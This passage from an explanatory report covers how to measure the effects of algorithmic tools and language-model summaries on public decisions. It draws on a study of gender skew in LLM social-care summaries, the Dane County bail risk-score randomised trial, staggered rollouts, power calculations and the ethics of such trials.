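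Gemma mostly left things out of the women's summaries or described them more vaguely. Almost none of the difference came from hallucination. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where the model had added one that wasn't in the record.

The differences per summary are small. Across the 3,702 summaries Gemma wrote for each gender, "complex" appeared about 1.7 more times per 100 summaries for men. A social worker reading a few summaries a week would be unlikely to notice this, but a council using such a model for thousands of people might still give women slightly less care for the same needs.

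Rickman did not measure whether that happens. A social worker usually meets the person, may already know the case and may read the full record. Some social workers might discount a vague summary and ask for more detail, which could even help the women. Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect an in-person assessment to remove the effect entirely, which is a reasonable but untested prediction.

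Researchers could test the prediction by giving social workers the same case with either the male or the female summary, chosen at random, and asking how many hours of care they would award. If the awards matched, the skew would matter much less. If women got fewer hours, the council would have evidence that the skew affects decisions, at least in an exercise.

Other tests of language models on case files have the same gap. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help track a family's progress towards agreed goals, but they missed developments that a trained social worker would need to interpret. The study did not measure any change in what happened to families.

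The results for Gemma and Llama 3 also do not carry over to newer models or to longer records. Rickman has published the code, so a council could run the same test on its own assistant, and would need to rerun it whenever the vendor changed the model.

### A randomised trial in bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested how a risk score affected real decisions. The score is much simpler than a language model, but the same study design would work for either.

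After an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner decides whether the person can go home on a signed promise to return or must first pay cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk of a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the commissioner can ignore.

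In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the score for every case but gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not predict or change the number, so the selection of cases that got a printout was effectively random.

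The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. An interim analysis covered 1,891 cases from the first year. Commissioners released 705 of 943 people (74.8 percent) on a promise when they did not see the score, and 705 of 948 (74.4 percent) when they did. The difference was 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the score seemed to have little effect.

That average combined changes in both directions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could check how often decisions matched the recommendation, because staff had calculated it even when the commissioner never saw it.

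| The score recommended | Decisions that matched when the score was hidden | Decisions that matched when the score was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a promise | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

Overall agreement rose from 69.9 to 75.5 percent. Commissioners became more lenient where the score recommended leniency and harsher where it recommended bail. These changes almost cancelled out in the overall release rate, so an auditor who compared only release rates would have concluded that the score had no effect on decisions.

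The full results, which Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, are similar. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, which indicates high risk, commissioners released 58 percent on a promise when they did not see the score and 45 percent when they did. Yet the trial found no significant change in new crime (27 percent without the score, 28 percent with it), missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

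The researchers suggest two reasons. The score may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones in this county, and bail itself may have deterred very few people. They estimate that the commissioner's choice would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested.

The paper concludes that the score "caused no harms". That is true of the outcomes it measured, but about 13 in 100 people with a score of 5 had to find bail money because commissioners saw their score. People with low scores benefited from commissioners seeing theirs.

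### Whether officials trusted the score too much

Agreeing with a machine more often is automation bias only if people do it without enough checking. Commissioners still went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, so they were not simply approving it. To judge whether the score helped or misled them, researchers need to know how often the decisions were right.

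Ben-Michael and colleagues define two mistakes a commissioner can make, which are releasing someone on a promise who then commits a crime and demanding bail from someone who would have committed none. Only the first shows up in police records, because nobody learns how a person required to post bail would have behaved if released without it. DWP's fraud model raised the same problem, known as selective labels.

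Random assignment gets round this. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, with these invented results:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise, then committed a crime | 200 | 180 |
| Released on a promise, committed no crime | 550 | 560 |
| Had to pay bail | 250 | 260 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would commit no crime if released on a promise. N is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups, because a digit in the case number sorted them. The commissioners demanded bail needlessly from N − 550 people without the score and N − 560 with it. Subtracting one from the other removes N:

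(N − 560) − (N − 550) = −10

The score therefore prevented 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases, of which 10 were needless demands for bail and 20 were releases that ended in crime. The method measures this reduction even though the total number of mistakes remains unknown.

The method found no significant improvement in the real interim data. Commissioners followed the score more often, but their decisions were no more accurate, either overall or when they overrode it. This is consistent with some over-reliance on a weak tool, but also with harmless changes in close cases.

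The framework can also estimate how the score would have performed alone. The estimate is a range, because the score recommended release for some people from whom commissioners demanded bail, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released without it. The range was still narrow enough to show that following the score alone would have led to needless demands for bail more often than the commissioners' decisions did. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that commissioners acting alone are clearly preferable if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio, the evidence does not settle which is better.

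The researchers gave Llama 3 only the facts used to calculate each person's score and asked it to choose between release and bail. It was also harsher than the commissioners, but they had a police officer's sworn account and heard from lawyers as well. No commissioner saw Llama 3's answers, so the exercise did not test how a language model's advice would affect a real official. A current model with the full file might do much better.

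A summary might well influence officials more than a score does, because a benefits official may read the summary instead of the file. A commissioner who distrusts a score of 5 can still review the rest of the case.

An agency could measure this with old files for which experts have already agreed on the right answer. It would randomly give officials the file alone, the file with a correct summary, or the file with a summary that omits something important. Suppose they wrongly refuse 8 percent of claims with the file alone, 5 percent with a correct summary and 20 percent with a faulty one. The faulty summary then raises the wrongful refusal rate by 12 percentage points compared with no summary and by 15 compared with a correct one. Lawyers would argue over both comparisons in the refused disability claim. The Home Office's pilot of interview summaries could measure neither difference, because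 specialists had removed the faulty summaries.

Officials may take more care in an exercise than on a busy day. A trial on live cases avoids that problem, but officials in the group without the assistant may use a chatbot anyway. Judging by Ontario's figures, many would. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

### Comparing decisions before and after a tool arrives

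Most agencies simply introduce a tool, and an overseer arrives later. The overseer can compare refusals before and after the tool was introduced, but other things may have changed at the same time, as they may have with Canada's Chinook spreadsheets.

After the trial in Dane County, for example, the county decided to show the score to commissioners in every eligible case from 3 January 2020, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The Covid-19 shutdown followed in March, according to a timeline by the research organisation MDRC (2023). Comparing bail decisions in 2019 and 2020 would therefore measure the pandemic's effects as well as the score's.

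Sometimes the other changes are part of the same reform. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the same score in June 2014 and trained its judges, magistrates and court staff in the standards for releasing people before trial. A study of more than 60,000 people found that courts used money bail less and released more people on a promise to return to court, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime, according to *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* by Arnold Ventures, which paid for the score's development. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) describes its subject as the "PSA-related policy changes". The training might have produced much of the result without the score.

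A staggered rollout, in which offices get the tool at different times, makes the comparison fairer. Offices that are still waiting show what would probably have happened without it. In this invented example, the northern office gets an assistant in July and the southern office has to wait until January:

| Office | Refusals, January to June | Refusals, July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
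| North | 30% | 35% | +5 points |
| South | 28% | 31% | +3 points |

Refusals rose by 5 points in the north. They also rose by 3 points in the south, perhaps because of a new eligibility rule, so the assistant's estimated effect is 5 − 3 = 2 points. A before-and-after comparison of the north alone would put the effect at 5 points.

This works only if refusals in the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. An overseer can check whether refusals in both offices moved together in earlier years, but a factory closure near one office in August could still distort the estimate. The choice of offices could also distort it, because managers often start with the keenest office or the one with the worst backlog, and either may have been changing already. Drawing lots to decide which offices start first solves much of this problem at little cost.

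The comparison can also go wrong once the south has the assistant. The north is then a poor guide to what would have happened in the south without it, especially if northern officials are checking the assistant's work less and less. An office that still has no assistant is a better comparison, but an agency that introduces the tool everywhere on the same day won't have one.

### How many cases a test needs

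Suppose officials refuse 30 percent of claims without an assistant and 33 percent with one. Those three extra refusals per 100 claims are a serious harm if the claims are valid, but a test with a few hundred cases could easily miss the difference because refusal rates vary by chance.

Researchers usually design a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size (its power), and only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Those choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.80 and give about 7.85 when squared before rounding. The number of cases needed in each group is:

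n = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) ÷ (0.33 − 0.30)²

n = 7.85 × 0.4311 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 3,760

The test therefore needs about 7,520 cases in all. Halving the effect roughly quadruples that number, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Change to detect | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Refusals rise from 30% to 40% | About 350 |
| Refusals rise from 30% to 33% | About 3,760 |
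| Refusals rise from 30% to 31% | About 33,300 |
| A rare harm rises from 1 in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 |

An office that decides 600 claims a year would take more than 12 years to collect 7,520 cases. A one-year test with 300 cases in each group could reliably detect only a rise from 30 to about 41 percent or more, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not rule out a smaller one. Several small offices can pool their cases if they use the same tool in the same way. Wisconsin's interim analysis, with about 945 cases in each group, could reliably detect a rise in cash bail from 25 to 31 percent but not a rise of 2 or 3 points.

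The test needs more cases if the agency assigns the tool to officials rather than to individual cases, because one strict official can affect many decisions. If each official decides 50 of the cases and their habits make those decisions slightly alike (a correlation of 0.02), the test needs nearly twice as many cases.

A test can be much smaller if it covers only the claims a fault affects. In the disability example, the faulty template caused 200 more people a year to be refused their benefit, out of 40,000 claims, which raised the refusal rate by half a percentage point. Starting from a refusal rate of 30 percent, a test of all claims would need about 132,500 in each group, and the agency would take more than six years to receive that many. But the template harmed people whose conditions vary from day to day. If they make 2,000 of the claims, their refusal rate rose by 10 points, and a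 test of their claims alone would need about 350 in each group. The agency would receive enough for both groups in a little over four months.

Researchers can choose the right group only if someone already suspects the fault, perhaps because of a charity's complaint or a pattern in successful appeals. Testing every possible group produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. Researchers should name the groups before they see the results, or check any unexpected finding on new cases.

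The rarest harms are easier to find by comparing summaries with their sources, as in the Home Office example.

### The ethics of randomising a tool

Randomisation seems unfair because two people with the same claim get different treatment depending on a digit. The objection is strongest when an agency has good evidence about a tool's effects. If the tool clearly prevents wrong refusals, withholding it hurts people, and if it clearly causes them, the agency shouldn't use it on anyone. When nobody knows whether the tool helps or harms, giving it to everyone is also an experiment on the public, and it produces much less information than a randomised trial.

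Harvard University's ethics board approved the Wisconsin trial. A person still made every decision, and people whose commissioner did not see the score got the same hearing they would have had before the county adopted it. A benefits agency running a similar trial could add protections, such as having a second official review any refusal and agreeing in advance when to stop early. But a second official who corrects mistakes also hides their effect on final decisions, so the agency should record the first official's decision before the review.

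Secrecy is harder to justify, because applicants for asylum or benefits arguably have a right to know when an agency uses AI on their claims. The method used in Wisconsin assumes that the person arrested does not know whether the commissioner saw the score, since knowing might change their behavior after release. An agency could instead tell everyone that a trial is under way and what the tool does, then tell each person which group they were in when it gives them the decision. In most benefit cases this would do little to weaken the test, because the outcome of interest is the decision itself.

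Deliberately giving officials faulty summaries of live cases would be wrong even with a second review. Researchers should use faulty summaries only with closed or invented files.

An agency can order a trial of its own tools, as Dane County did. The council that coordinates the county's justice system decided in 2017 to introduce the score and designed the study with a research group at Harvard Law School. Arnold Ventures, which had funded the score, also helped fund the research. That is a potential conflict of interest, although the unflattering results suggest that it did not determine the findings. The county extended the score to all eligible cases four years before the final report appeared, so the trial did not inform that decision.

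Agencies that expect embarrassing results have little reason to volunteer for a trial. A legislature could pass a law requiring one or make it a condition of funding. Auditors can usually demand records and recommend a trial, but the agency may refuse, as Supply Ontario did with part of one recommendation. A judge hearing one person's case can order the agency to produce documents, but cannot easily run an experiment on thousands of other people's claims. Outside researchers can run paired tests without permission if they have suitable records and the same model and prompt. Rickman had records from a council and used models that anyone can download. Researchers cannot run an exact test of the Home Office's asylum summaries because it has refused to release its prompt.

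### From an average effect to one person's claim

Suppose a commissioner saw a man's score of 5 and demanded bail, and the man now blames the score. According to the Wisconsin trial, commissioners demand bail from 55 of every 100 people with that score when they see it and from 42 when they do not.

If the score never made a commissioner more lenient towards someone with a 5, then 42 of the 55 would have had to pay anyway and the other 13 had to pay because of the score. The chance that this man is one of the 13 is 13 ÷ 55, or about 24 percent. A civil court that asks whether the score more likely than not caused him to have to pay would reject his claim on that evidence.

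But the trial does not prove that the score always moved decisions in the same direction. At the other extreme, all 55 might have gone home on a promise without the score, while the 42 who would have had to pay without it were released because of it. The totals would be the same. This is very implausible for a high score, but the trial alone cannot rule it out, so it puts the man's chance anywhere from 24 to 100 percent.

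Evidence from a defendant's own hearing could narrow the range. At one Dane County hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution asked for $300 in bail and the defence asked for release on a promise. The official hearing the case called it "a close call" and chose to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The score helped the defendant, and the official's remark is better evidence of the score's effect on him than any average. But an official who found the case that close might have released him without the score.
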